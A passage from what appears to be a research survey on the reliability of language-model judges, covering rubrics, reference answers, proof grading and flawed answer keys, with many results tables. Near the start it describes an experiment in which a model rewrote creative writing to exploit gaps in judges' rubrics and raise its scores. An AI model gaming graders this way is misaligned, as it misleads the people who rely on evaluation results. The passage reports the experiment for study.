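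| Judge | Unaltered pairs | Worse answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +3.28 | −0.11 |
| QwQ-32B | +1.68 | −2.16 |
| o4-mini | +0.57 | −0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.54 | −0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.40 | −2.21 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −0.25 | −0.59 |

On average, the rubric had small effects, raising accuracy by 1.0 point on the unaltered pairs and lowering it by 1.0 on the rewritten ones. With 1,056 pairs, a single accuracy figure is uncertain by nearly 3 points either way. Judging the same pairs twice makes the comparison more precise, but differences of less than a point could easily be chance. All six judges did worse with the rubric on the rewritten pairs, which is stronger evidence, but they all saw the same answers, so their results aren't independent. The paper's own example of the reversal, a gain of 4.74 points that became a loss of 1.66, comes from giving DeepSeek-V3 a reference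 answer, not a rubric.

The survey says that such a reversal would not occur in holistic evaluation. But the rewriting also lowered the accuracy of judges without a rubric, by 1.9 points on average and by 3.9 for GPT-4o-mini. It made bad answers look better to almost every judge, and the rubric slightly increased this effect.

In a smaller test, DeepSeek-R1 rewrote pieces of creative writing to exploit gaps in their rubrics, and an attack counted as successful if the score rose by at least half a point. The success rate was 8 to 12 percentage points higher than for unmodified pieces, depending on the judge. This shows that judges with incomplete rubrics can be fooled, but the test did not compare them with judges that had no rubric, so it does not show that the rubrics were responsible.

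There is stronger evidence that a bad rubric can make a judge less accurate, even on ordinary answers. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which carelessly generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of hard answer pairs, from 55.6% to 42.9%. The cause could be missing criteria, wrong criteria or both.

### A catch-all item

The easiest fix is to add an item such as "Is everything in the answer accurate?" This covers every factual error, but the judge has to find each one unaided, much as in holistic scoring.

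The MedHallu test gives some idea of how well this works, because one of its rubrics used the same 12 general criteria for every question, including one that the answer must contain no factual errors. The table shows how often each judge ranked the correct answer above the false one. Ties count as half, so chance is 50%.

| Judge | General rubric, all pairs | General rubric, hardest pairs | Fact-specific lists, hardest pairs |
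|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 64% | 79% |
| Llama 3 70B | 65% | 50% | 77% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58% | 40% | 74% |

For GPT-4.1, the items on factual accuracy accounted for most of the difference in scores between correct and false answers. On the hardest pairs, Llama did no better than chance with the general rubric, and Qwen more often scored the false answer higher. A catch-all item therefore seems useful for a judge with knowledge of the subject but risky for one without it. Farrow and colleagues did not test this directly by adding such an item to an existing checklist and measuring the change.

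### Criteria that subtract points

Criteria that deduct points avoid the dilution of averaging, but someone must foresee each error. HealthBench has such criteria, yet most injected errors left its scores unchanged.

Li and colleagues say their loophole attacks had a weak effect on role-play because the judge there subtracted points for specific faults. The results only partly support this. The attacks barely worked on three judges, but the success rate roughly doubled on the two judges trained to reason at length, from 15% to 30% on QwQ-32B and from 13% to 25% on DeepSeek-R1. Role-play also differs from creative writing in other ways, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of subtracting points.

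In the same study, judges that assessed all qualities of a role-play dialogue together never reported more than about 15 problems, even when the dialogue had as many as 20 known ones. Judges that assessed each quality separately did not have this limit, but they reported one or two problems even in dialogues that had none.

### A separate holistic pass

A developer could instead run the checklist and a holistic judgement in separate requests, and lower the grade if either reveals a problem. Because the holistic judge doesn't see the checklist, the checklist can't distract it, and any problem it finds lowers the grade regardless of the checklist's scoring formula.

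In the made-up example, a list with 35% coverage catches 31% of errors and holistic scoring catches 45%. If the two miss errors independently, they catch 62% together. Their false alarm rates of 5% and 20% combine to 24%. Youden's J is then 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the list and 0.25 for holistic scoring when used alone. The gain would be smaller if both tend to miss the same subtle errors.

No study in this section tested this combination on injected errors. The retrieval check comes closest, since it ran separately on pairs that the criteria had failed to distinguish. It flagged many original answers, so the combination would probably raise false alarms too. A variant is to have the second judge list errors freely, but that also raises false alarms.

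### Choosing better criteria

The remaining remedy is to write more complete lists of criteria. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested this on due diligence, the checking of documents before a business deal. The researchers' system read the documents and proposed criteria in several ways, such as going through each contract provision or following a company's name across files. They compared its proposals with lists of 58 to 73 criteria written by experts.

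On four tasks kept out of development, the system proposed between 336 and 478 criteria per task, which matched 87.6% of the experts' criteria on average. When it had to choose the best 60 without seeing the experts' lists, the share fell to 34.9%. Choosing 60 using the experts' lists preserved the full 87.6%, so the system had proposed the useful criteria but failed to select them. It ranked a criterion higher the more it resembled its nearest neighbours, which favours repeated ideas over rare ones. Even when the system could choose 200 criteria, its selection matched only 72.2%.

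Each new way of searching the documents added 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria in the same ways added at most 1.5. These figures all rely on a language model's decisions about which criteria matched, and no person checked them.

With the made-up detection rates from earlier, a list needs 53% coverage to break even, so 34.9% would be too low and 87.6% would be well above the threshold. But Karkehabadi and colleagues measured coverage of the experts' criteria, not of errors, and no judge used their lists to grade an answer. Even a perfect copy of an expert's list would omit the same errors as the original. Doctors wrote the HealthBench criteria, and 58% of the injected errors still did not change the score.

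## Correct reference answers on mathematical and factual questions

A catch-all item helps only if the judge has the relevant subject knowledge. A correct reference answer supplies that knowledge. With the reference "43", a judge grading the egg problem only has to compare 47 with 43 instead of working out 60 − 17.

Judges agree with experts much more often when they have a correct reference answer, especially on questions they could not answer themselves. The benefit is less consistent for mathematical proofs, where the judge must also decide how many points to deduct for each flaw.

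### From solving to comparing

Without a reference, a judge may miss an error because it can't solve the problem. For example, a judge that calculates 60 − 17 as 47 will approve a solution that makes the same mistake. A judge that can solve the problem may still miss the error if it follows the given solution instead of working out its own. A reference from someone who knows the answer helps in both cases. A reference that the judge wrote itself before seeing the solution adds no knowledge, so it can help only in the second case.

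*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential study of model judges, reports the second problem. GPT-4 misjudged answers to elementary mathematics questions that it solved correctly when asked separately. The researchers then tried three judging prompts on 10 mathematics questions from MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-part questions. With each prompt, GPT-4 compared answers from two much weaker models, seeing each pair in both orders, for a total of 20 judgements per prompt.

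With the plain prompt, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of the 20 cases. It made this mistake in 6 cases when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, and in 3 when it solved the problem in a separate request and then received its own solution as a reference.

In many cases, GPT-4 solved the problem first and still made exactly the same mistake as the answers it was grading. The separate request may have helped by hiding those answers from GPT-4. But with so few questions, the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance. The test also did not measure false alarms.

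### 1,200 answers graded by people

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, ran a much larger test, which they updated in April 2026. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions about business and finance, each with a full worked answer. The researchers added the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, whose reference answers GPT-4 had written. Fifteen of those answers had the wrong result or reached the right one by invalid reasoning, and the researchers corrected them before the test.

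Six models answered all 200 questions. Three people graded each of the 1,200 answers, with instructions to fail an answer if any part of it was wrong. After dropping the 14% without a clear verdict, the researchers had 1,036 answers for single-answer grading. They also made 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

The models made these errors themselves; none were injected. The references were also more realistic than those in the FBI study, where each reference was the original answer that had been altered to produce the faulty one. Here the references and the answers came from different authors, so a judge had to decide which differences between them mattered.

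Five of the six models also served as judges. Each graded with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human reference. The researchers took the majority verdict from five runs. For pairs, they also swapped the order of the answers and counted a changed verdict as a tie.

They measured agreement with the human graders by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

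κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each pass half of the answers at random, they will agree 50% of the time. If they instead agree 80% of the time, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. When half of the answers are sound, kappa equals Youden's J, so a judge can't raise it by failing everything.

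The table shows kappa on the pairs. It separates the questions that each judge had answered correctly from those it had answered wrongly.

| Judge | Right: no reference | Right: own | Right: human | Wrong: no reference | Wrong: own | Wrong: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
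| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

When GPT-4o judged answers to questions it could not answer itself, its agreement score was 0.30 with no reference answer, 0.16 when given its own answer as the reference, and 0.83 when given a human-written one. If it never declared a tie, these scores would mean it chose the correct answer in about 65%, 58% and 92% of pairs. Four of the five judges gained far more from the human reference on questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right. Yi 1.5 34B gained about the same on both, 0.43 and 0.46.

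Single-answer grading was harder, but human references again raised kappa on the questions a judge had got wrong. GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.16 without a reference to 0.81 with one, and the other four judges' kappas rose from 0.03–0.18 to 0.56–0.69. A reworded prompt gave similar results.

A reference can also make up for a weaker judge. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could grade the same answers better with a human reference than GPT-4o could without one. In single-answer grading, Qwen's kappa with the reference was 0.54 on the questions it could answer and 0.56 on the rest. GPT-4o's kappa without a reference was 0.46 and 0.16, respectively.

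*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), an earlier study, similarly reports that models that had answered a question wrongly still judged other answers to it accurately once they had the reference answer.

These judges date from 2024, and newer models can answer many more of the questions. Newer judges should therefore need a reference less often, but it should help them just as much when they do.

### References that the judge writes itself

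The same table shows when Zheng and colleagues' method is safe. In the pairwise test, on questions that a judge could answer, seeing its own solution raised agreement for all five judges, by 0.04 to 0.22. The judge could already have worked out everything in the solution, so the gain probably came from having an independent answer to compare with the two it was judging. In single-answer grading, however, agreement rose by about 0.06 for three judges and fell by up to 0.07 for the other two.

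On questions that a judge could not answer correctly, its own solution was wrong by definition. When the judges compared other answers with these wrong solutions, agreement on pairs fell for four judges and stayed the same for Phi-4.

A developer usually doesn't know in advance which of these two groups a question belongs to. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions and 75% of the MT-Bench questions correctly, so between a quarter and a third of the references it wrote itself would have been wrong.

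References that judges write themselves also do little to stop them favouring their own answers. The judges wrongly accepted more incorrect answers when the answers were their own, and the gap was particularly large when they had no reference or had written it themselves. Human-written references narrowed the gap and reduced both wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections. *Reference-Guided Verdict* likewise found no significant sign that judges with references preferred their own answers.

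### Is it the correctness that helps?

Human references might help because experts explain things clearly, or because any extra text makes the judge more careful. To find out, Krumdick and colleagues compared five options on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. They gave judges the human reference, GPT-4o's own answer (which people had confirmed to be correct), no reference, a reference from an unrelated question, or a version of the human reference that people had edited to look similar but reach a different result. The table gives kappa in single-answer grading for all five judges together.

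| Reference | All answers | Judge had answered correctly | Judge had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, confirmed correct | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| From another question | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The confirmed GPT-4o answers gave most of the benefit of the human ones. The 0.08 gap between them is about as large as the uncertainty in the two figures. So a developer can probably have a model draft the references and pay people only to check them. The researchers also recommend this as a minimum.

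The results for unrelated references are harder to interpret. The overall kappa suggests that they did no harm, but kappa in each of the two groups was lower than with no reference. This can happen because kappa depends on how many answers in each group are correct. Unrelated references gave no clear benefit, so extra text alone does not explain the gain.

Deliberately wrong references hurt the judges' performance the most. The judges rejected many correct answers for not matching the reference, although sometimes a judge noticed the mistake and overruled the reference. A judge that follows its reference faithfully should reject those answers, so the low kappa reflects the quality of the reference at least as much as that of the judge.

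### Which way judges err without a reference

*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) first tested whether judges knew the material they had to grade, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. In experiments covering three languages, judges without a reference gave wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of their correct-or-incorrect verdicts in some settings.

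The 85% figure is the most extreme case. A reversed verdict is not always a better one, but when the researchers compared a subset of the verdicts with human annotations, the changes generally agreed with the annotations. The researchers suggest testing a judge with references on a sample of the material before relying on it without references.

Judges are similarly generous when they assign scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* had 12 judges rate answers to 5,000 prompts without a reference, and the scores clustered near the top of the scale. The paper's explanation is that most answers look strong when a judge reads them on their own. If so, an injected error that leaves the answer fluent would barely lower the score, because nothing in the text draws attention to it.

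A reference does not settle every factual question either. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), which covers short factual answers, warns that a judge given only references inherits any gaps in them. The risk is smaller for questions with one right answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found that references helped on such questions but not on news summaries, where many different texts are acceptable.

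### A final result or a full solution

If a reference gives only the final result, a judge cannot use it to find a wrong step in an answer that still reaches the correct result. A judge that only compared results would therefore accept all 720 solutions that Taşaltı and colleagues altered.

A worked solution lets the judge compare each step of an answer with the reference. For this reason, the human references in *No Free Labels* contain the whole chain of reasoning, and the graders failed answers for a mistake anywhere in the chain. The reasoning in the references needs checking too. Some of the 15 faulty MT-Bench references had invalid reasoning that a check of only the final results would have missed.

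*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses separate graders for final answers and proofs. The final-answer grader mainly has to recognise the same result in a different format. The proof grader, which runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gets a reference solution and specific grading guidelines. The researchers consider the proof grader a reasonable proxy for experts but not a full substitute, so they base their main results on human grading.

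None of the studies in this section compared a bare result with a worked solution as the reference for the same judge and the same answers, so how much the steps add is unknown. The steps should help a judge notice errors that leave the final result unchanged, since comparing results can't reveal them. The closest evidence comes from proofs, many of which have no final result to compare.

### Reference solutions and marking schemes for proofs

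Olympiad competitions usually grade proofs from 0 to 7. Graders use a marking scheme, much like a weighted checklist, that lists the steps that earn points on one problem and the standard deductions. An AI judge can receive a reference solution, a marking scheme or both, and *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tested every combination.

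Three models each attempted 145 competition problems, which gave 435 proofs. Five experts with competition experience graded the proofs using marking schemes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written from the reference solutions, but they could give credit for other valid approaches. Where two experts graded the same proof, their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. As in *No Free Labels*, the errors were ones the models had made themselves, rather than planted ones.

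The table shows how far each judge's score was from the experts' on average, in points.

| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

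A reference solution reduced every judge's average error by 0.1 to 0.6 points, and a marking scheme reduced it by 0.6 to 1.5 points. Ma and colleagues describe using both as a small further improvement, mainly for o3. For the other five judges, the average error was slightly larger with both than with the marking scheme alone, although most of these differences are within the margin of uncertainty.

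All six judges gave too many points when they had neither aid, by between 0.9 and 2.6 on average. The over-scoring was worst on bad proofs, where it matters most. Without the aids, o3 over-scored proofs that experts had given 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7. On good proofs, which experts had given 5 to 7 points, o3 gave 0.8 points more with both aids than without them. The aids therefore lowered o3's scores for bad proofs and raised them for good ones, which a uniform change in strictness could not do.

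The marking scheme's large benefit should be discounted somewhat, because the experts had used the same scheme. A judge told to deduct two points for a missing lemma will match the experts better even if it notices no additional errors. When the researchers gave o3 the reference solution with a different marking scheme, its accuracy fell on every measure. The reference solution doesn't assign points, so its smaller effect may be closer to the judge's actual improvement at spotting errors.

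Proofs also limit how far a reference can compensate for a weak judge. GPT-4o with a marking scheme had an average error of 1.83, no better than o3 or GPT-5 without any aid. The finance questions, where the small Qwen model overtook GPT-4o, mostly required the judge to compare figures and facts. To grade a proof, the judge has to understand the reference argument and work out which parts of it appear in the proof being graded.

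### Does the rubric have to come from the graders?

In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of a shared marking scheme by having the model write its own. They used 90 proofs of hard problems from International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists and a second set of proofs from MathArena, a site that publishes expert grades for model-written solutions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the proofs in three ways. The first used a basic prompt to find every error and then give a score. In the second, the model also received a reference solution, chosen from a large collection for its similarity to the proof being graded. In the third, the model broke that reference solution into its main steps, divided seven points among them, and graded the proof with the resulting rubric.

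The table uses quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for numerical grades in which a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. The ranges cover four variants of the rubric.

| What the judge used | MathArena: kappa | MathArena: average error | Shortlist: kappa | Shortlist: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.36 | 2.32 | 0.43 | 1.76 |
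| Similar reference solution | 0.42 | 2.27 | 0.55 | 1.58 |
| Reference and its own rubric | 0.67–0.73 | 1.26–1.50 | 0.64–0.72 | 1.19–1.36 |

The rubric again made the larger difference, and this time the judge had not seen how the experts allocated points. Averaging repeated runs mostly gave no consistent improvement, so more computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

But much of the gain was in awarding partial credit. With the basic prompt, the judge already separated complete proofs from flawed ones well, but it had trouble telling worthless attempts from half-finished ones and almost never gave less than 3 points. On MathArena, only 32% of its scores were within a point of the experts', whereas giving every proof the most common grade would have put 56% within a point. With a rubric, 61% to 67% were. The three versions would have looked much more alike in a test that only measured whether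 the judge penalised a faulty proof at all.

AI judges have similar trouble with the severity of errors in students' work. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the two strongest judges, Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3 Pro, were at least two points off on 26% and 29% of solutions, and GPT-5.2 was on 41%. The most common cause in the worst cases was disagreement over how serious an error was. For example, after a calculation mistake, judges often gave credit for later reasoning that wasn't in the solution.

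### Errors injected into correct proofs

The proof studies discussed so far used natural errors. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, injected errors by hand into official-style solutions of the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They chose a target grade at random, then added flaws that should lower the score to that grade under the marking scheme, such as imprecise notation or a lemma applied without justification. Two experts graded each of the 48 resulting proofs, and their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.76.

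Fourteen models graded the proofs, first with neither the reference solution nor the marking scheme, then with both. This set-up favours the aids about as much as possible. The researchers made the flawed proofs by altering the reference solution, so a judge could in principle find every flaw by comparing the two line by line. The marking scheme also covers every injected error, because the researchers picked the errors from it.

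Even so, the aids raised kappa by only 0.06 on average. No judge's kappa exceeded 0.53 without them or reached 0.70 with them. In the FBI study, GPT-4-Turbo missed only 4% of reasoning errors when it had the original answer as a reference, but that study used easier problems and a lenient counting rule.

The type of error may explain part of the difference. With a reference, GPT-4-Turbo caught contradictions far more reliably than omissions, and a missing justification is an omission. The measures also differ, since a judge that notices a gap but takes off one point instead of four counts as detecting the error but scores lower on agreement. Ospanov and colleagues did not report how often judges named the injected flaws, so we can't tell from their figures whether a judge missed a flaw or noticed it and took off the wrong number of points. They used 48 proofs of six problems, so small differences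 between judges also mean little.

Some small judges, such as GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, agreed with the experts more when they had neither aid. The researchers found that such models often could not follow the reference solution and made things up. Qwen3.5-9B also did worse with the aids on a second set of faulty proofs, which a language model had written. Its scores were too high by an average of 0.6 points without the aids and 3.2 points with them.

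One possible explanation is that a weak judge credits the faulty copy with steps that appear only in the reference's complete proof. The results from Ma and colleagues fit this explanation, since all six of their judges gave higher scores with a marking scheme and a reference solution than with the scheme alone. Neither team tested it directly. After training on graded faulty proofs, Qwen3.5-9B gave scores that were only 0.3 points too high with the aids.

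For stronger judges, much of the difficulty seems to be in choosing the grade. Ospanov and colleagues kept the reference and marking scheme the same but had the judge argue for each possible grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rate how fair the arguments were. Compared with a majority vote over 16 ordinary gradings, agreement with experts (kappa) rose from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, but only from 0.64 to 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had agreed with the experts most to begin with.

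## References that are wrong, incomplete or one of many good answers

A correct reference answer helps a judge catch errors, but many references in use are wrong or incomplete. A judge that relies on a wrong reference rejects correct answers and accepts answers that contain the same mistake. Even a correct reference can lead a judge to mark equally good answers as wrong if the judge treats every difference as an error.

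### Which mistakes a wrong reference causes

The right answer to the egg problem is 43. The table shows the verdicts of a judge that marks each answer right or wrong solely by whether it matches the reference.

| Reference | Sound answer: 43 | Faulty answer: 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: 43 | Accepts it, correctly | Rejects it, correctly |
| Wrong in another way: 53 | Rejects it (false alarm) | Rejects it, for the wrong reason |
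| Wrong in the same way: 47 | Rejects it (false alarm) | Accepts it (missed error) |

When the reference is 53, the judge is right about the faulty answer only by luck. Its explanation would probably be wrong, so it would fail a test that requires it to name the error.

Suppose a share *r* of the references is wrong, and a share *s* of the faulty answers to those questions contain the same mistake as the reference. Then:

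false alarm rate = *r*

share of errors missed = *r* × *s*

If 10% of references are wrong and 20% of the faulty answers to those questions match the wrong reference, the judge rejects 10% of sound answers and misses 2% of errors. So wrong references mostly cause false alarms, unless the references and answers tend to contain the same mistakes, which is more likely when similar models wrote both.

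A wrong reference can lead a judge to reject sound answers. Like other false alarms, these make up a larger share of the judge's rejections when most answers are sound. If 95% of answers are sound, 5% of references are wrong and no faulty answer matches a wrong reference, 49% of the rejections by a judge that follows its references are false alarms.

### How often references are wrong

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an audit of physics benchmarks, found an even higher share. Physicists examined 250 questions from four benchmarks after the original grader had rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's answers to them. They attributed the rejection to a faulty question or reference in 143 cases, grader error in 95 and model error in 12.

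Most grader mistakes came from programs that did not recognise a correct formula written in a different form. On the two benchmarks that used a language model as a judge, the question or reference was at fault in 104 of 120 cases, the judge in 7 and the answering model in 9. One reference answer from another benchmark gave the minimum speed of a flowing medium as a formula that always equals zero.

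These counts combine wrong references with ambiguous questions. The decisions were also hard. Two reviewers disagreed on 56 of the 196 questions they both examined, and a third reviewer decided those cases.

On a fifth benchmark, CMT-Benchmark, Ansari and colleagues kept the same judge and corrected only the questions and references. Experts repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped one, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The score may have risen partly because the clearer questions were easier to answer.

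Flawed references do not always change how models rank. *From Small to Large* (2026) used a language model to check the answer keys of 612 medical questions, most chosen because leading models disagreed or every model had missed them. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, still rejected it on 125 questions. Removing these questions raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points but left their order almost unchanged. Most of the flawed keys were not plainly wrong. Among the 445 questions that divided the leading models, the audit found 4 wrong keys, 2 outdated ones, 15 with an equally defensible alternative and 39 that were ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

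### When the answer contains the same mistake

To fill in the whole table above, a tester could grade each original and its faulty copy against three references: the original, the faulty copy, and a copy with a different error. In *Judging Against the Reference* (January 2026, revised June), Lee, Hwang and colleagues ran most of this experiment on short factual answers.

The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of three collections, NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ, and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. They replaced each reference with a wrong one. In a random swap, they used another answer of the same type from the same collection, so the number of University of California campuses might change from 10 to 126. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" when the question was what Iceland is made of.

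GPT-4o wrote one sentence that matched the original reference and another that matched the swapped reference. Thirteen judges graded both sentences against each reference. The researchers counted a verdict as correct if the judge accepted the sentence that matched the reference it was given or rejected the sentence that didn't, even when that reference was false.

On SciQ, a set of science questions, random swaps reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The average doesn't show how much the judges differed. The next table shows the share of answers that some judges accepted when the reference was wrong.

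| Judge | Faulty answers that match the wrong reference | Sound answers that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained to reason | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to reason | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |

GPT-5 almost always followed the wrong reference, so it missed nearly all the errors that the reference also contained and rejected nearly all the sound answers. GPT-4o rejected both the flawed and the sound answers, while the small reasoning model usually accepted both.

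Lee and colleagues conclude that judges rely on their own knowledge and disregard the reference. This doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's results. If GPT-4o had graded only from its own knowledge, it would have accepted the sound answers, but it rejected 85.5% of them. It apparently accepted an answer only if the answer agreed with both the reference and the model's own knowledge.

Other results do show that the judges' beliefs matter. When the researchers chose a swapped reference that agreed with a judge's own answer, accuracy barely dropped. It dropped more when the swap was to a famous person than to an obscure one, and more on questions about stable facts than on questions about facts that change quickly.

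Real mistakes in references are usually more believable than an answer like "126 campuses", so the plausible swaps are the better guide to practice. When the reference was a plausible swap, GPT-4o accepted 61% to 80% of the faulty answers that matched it, depending on the collection, and the other twelve judges accepted at least 76%. The researchers kept a plausible swap only if all thirteen judges rejected it when asked directly whether it was correct. The judges could therefore recognise these answers as wrong, but usually accepted them once the prompt presented them as the reference.

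The researchers deliberately gave these answers the same mistake as the reference. An answer and a reference can also share a mistake unintentionally when the judge writes its own reference. *No Free Labels* and *Do Before You Judge* (2025) both found that judges became less accurate when the reference they had written was wrong.

### When a judge should overrule the reference

On SciQ, GPT-5's accuracy was 95.3% measured against the swapped references and 4.7% measured against the facts. The two figures always add up to 100% because the two standards require opposite verdicts on both answers. Whether GPT-5 did well therefore depends on whether a judge is supposed to follow the reference even when it is wrong. GPT-4o scored about 50% by either standard, which is no better than guessing.

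Sometimes the reference defines what counts as correct. A test might ask who held an office on a certain date, or what a company's refund policy allows, and a judge that relies on outdated or general knowledge would grade such answers wrongly. *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark of judges that use references, goes further in its prompt for mathematics problems, which tells the judge to compare only the final results and not to check for itself whether the answer is correct.

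At other times, the reference is only someone's attempt at the right answer. If it contains an arithmetic error, a judge that notices the error and overrules the reference avoids rejecting a correct answer, as judges sometimes did when Krumdick and colleagues gave them deliberately wrong references.

A judge can't tell from the reference alone which situation it is in, so the developer has to specify it in the prompt. A developer who isn't sure that the references are right could have the judge follow them when grading but report any doubts separately. A person could then check the reference, and the judge wouldn't change the grade on its own. The swap experiments did not test this arrangement.

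### Whether stronger judges follow references better

Lee and colleagues argue that greater model capacity does not solve the problem. Their results support this claim only for model size, and mainly among models that don't reason at length before answering. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each judge lost with random swaps.

| Judge | SciQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.3 | 23.7 |
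| Qwen3-30B | 49.3 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to reason | 40.0 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained to reason | 13.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 37.3 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

The larger Qwen3 model lost slightly more accuracy than the smaller one without reasoning training, but much less with it. GPT-5 lost very little on any of the four collections. GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ in many ways, so the Qwen models give a cleaner comparison. Their results suggest that size helps once a model has learned to reason, although two models are weak evidence.

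Prompting a model to reason did not have the same effect. It raised GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points with random swaps but lowered it from 22.0 to 17.8 with plausible ones. The researchers read 50 explanations from cases where reasoning turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge. In one case, both the reference and the answer named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o wrote that the right answer was Shere Khan and marked the matching answer incorrect.

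Explicitly telling the judge to use only the reference helped more consistently. This cut GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points with random swaps, but only from 22.0 to 20.2 with plausible ones.

Following the reference more closely improves a judge's grading only if the reference is right. Checking references therefore becomes more important as newer judges follow them more closely.

### References that pull scores towards them

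A flawed reference can also affect a numerical score. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) gave five judges reference answers, each labelled with its score from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o took turns writing the references that deserved scores of 1 to 4 and checking each other's work.

When the reference had a score between 1 and 4, three of the judges tended to give answers scores similar to the reference's. A full-mark reference did not have this effect, and it brought the judges' scores closest to human ones. It also changed between 35% and 49% of the scores the judges had given without a reference. Since agreement with people generally improved, many of these changes were probably corrections.

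The results suggest that developers should not use a mediocre answer as a reference, even if it is labelled with its true score. If a judge's scores cluster around 3 because the reference scored 3, an injected error can't lower them as much. The experiment did not include flawed references labelled as perfect, so it does not measure how much those would shift the scores.

A judge's own guess may act as a reference in a similar way. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested a judge on answers from HaluEval, a collection that pairs correct answers with made-up ones. When the judge saw the question and the answer but no source material, it flagged 54% of the correct answers. When it saw the answer alone, it flagged only 20%, and its balanced accuracy was 0.145 higher. The researchers think the question led the judge to form its own answer and then reject anything that differed. The two prompts also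 differed in wording, so this explanation is tentative.

### A correct summary that caused false alarms

An article can have many good summaries, because writers choose different facts to include. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho studied how a correct reference summary affects a judge looking for errors. They used 310 machine-written summaries from FRANK, a collection of news summaries in which people labelled each sentence as sound or faulty. They tested the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, under four conditions.

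| What the judge had besides the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Sound sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| A human-written reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| The article and the reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the article made it far more accurate by stopping it from flagging most sound sentences. Adding the reference undid about three quarters of this gain. The judge caught more errors, but its false alarm rate more than doubled.

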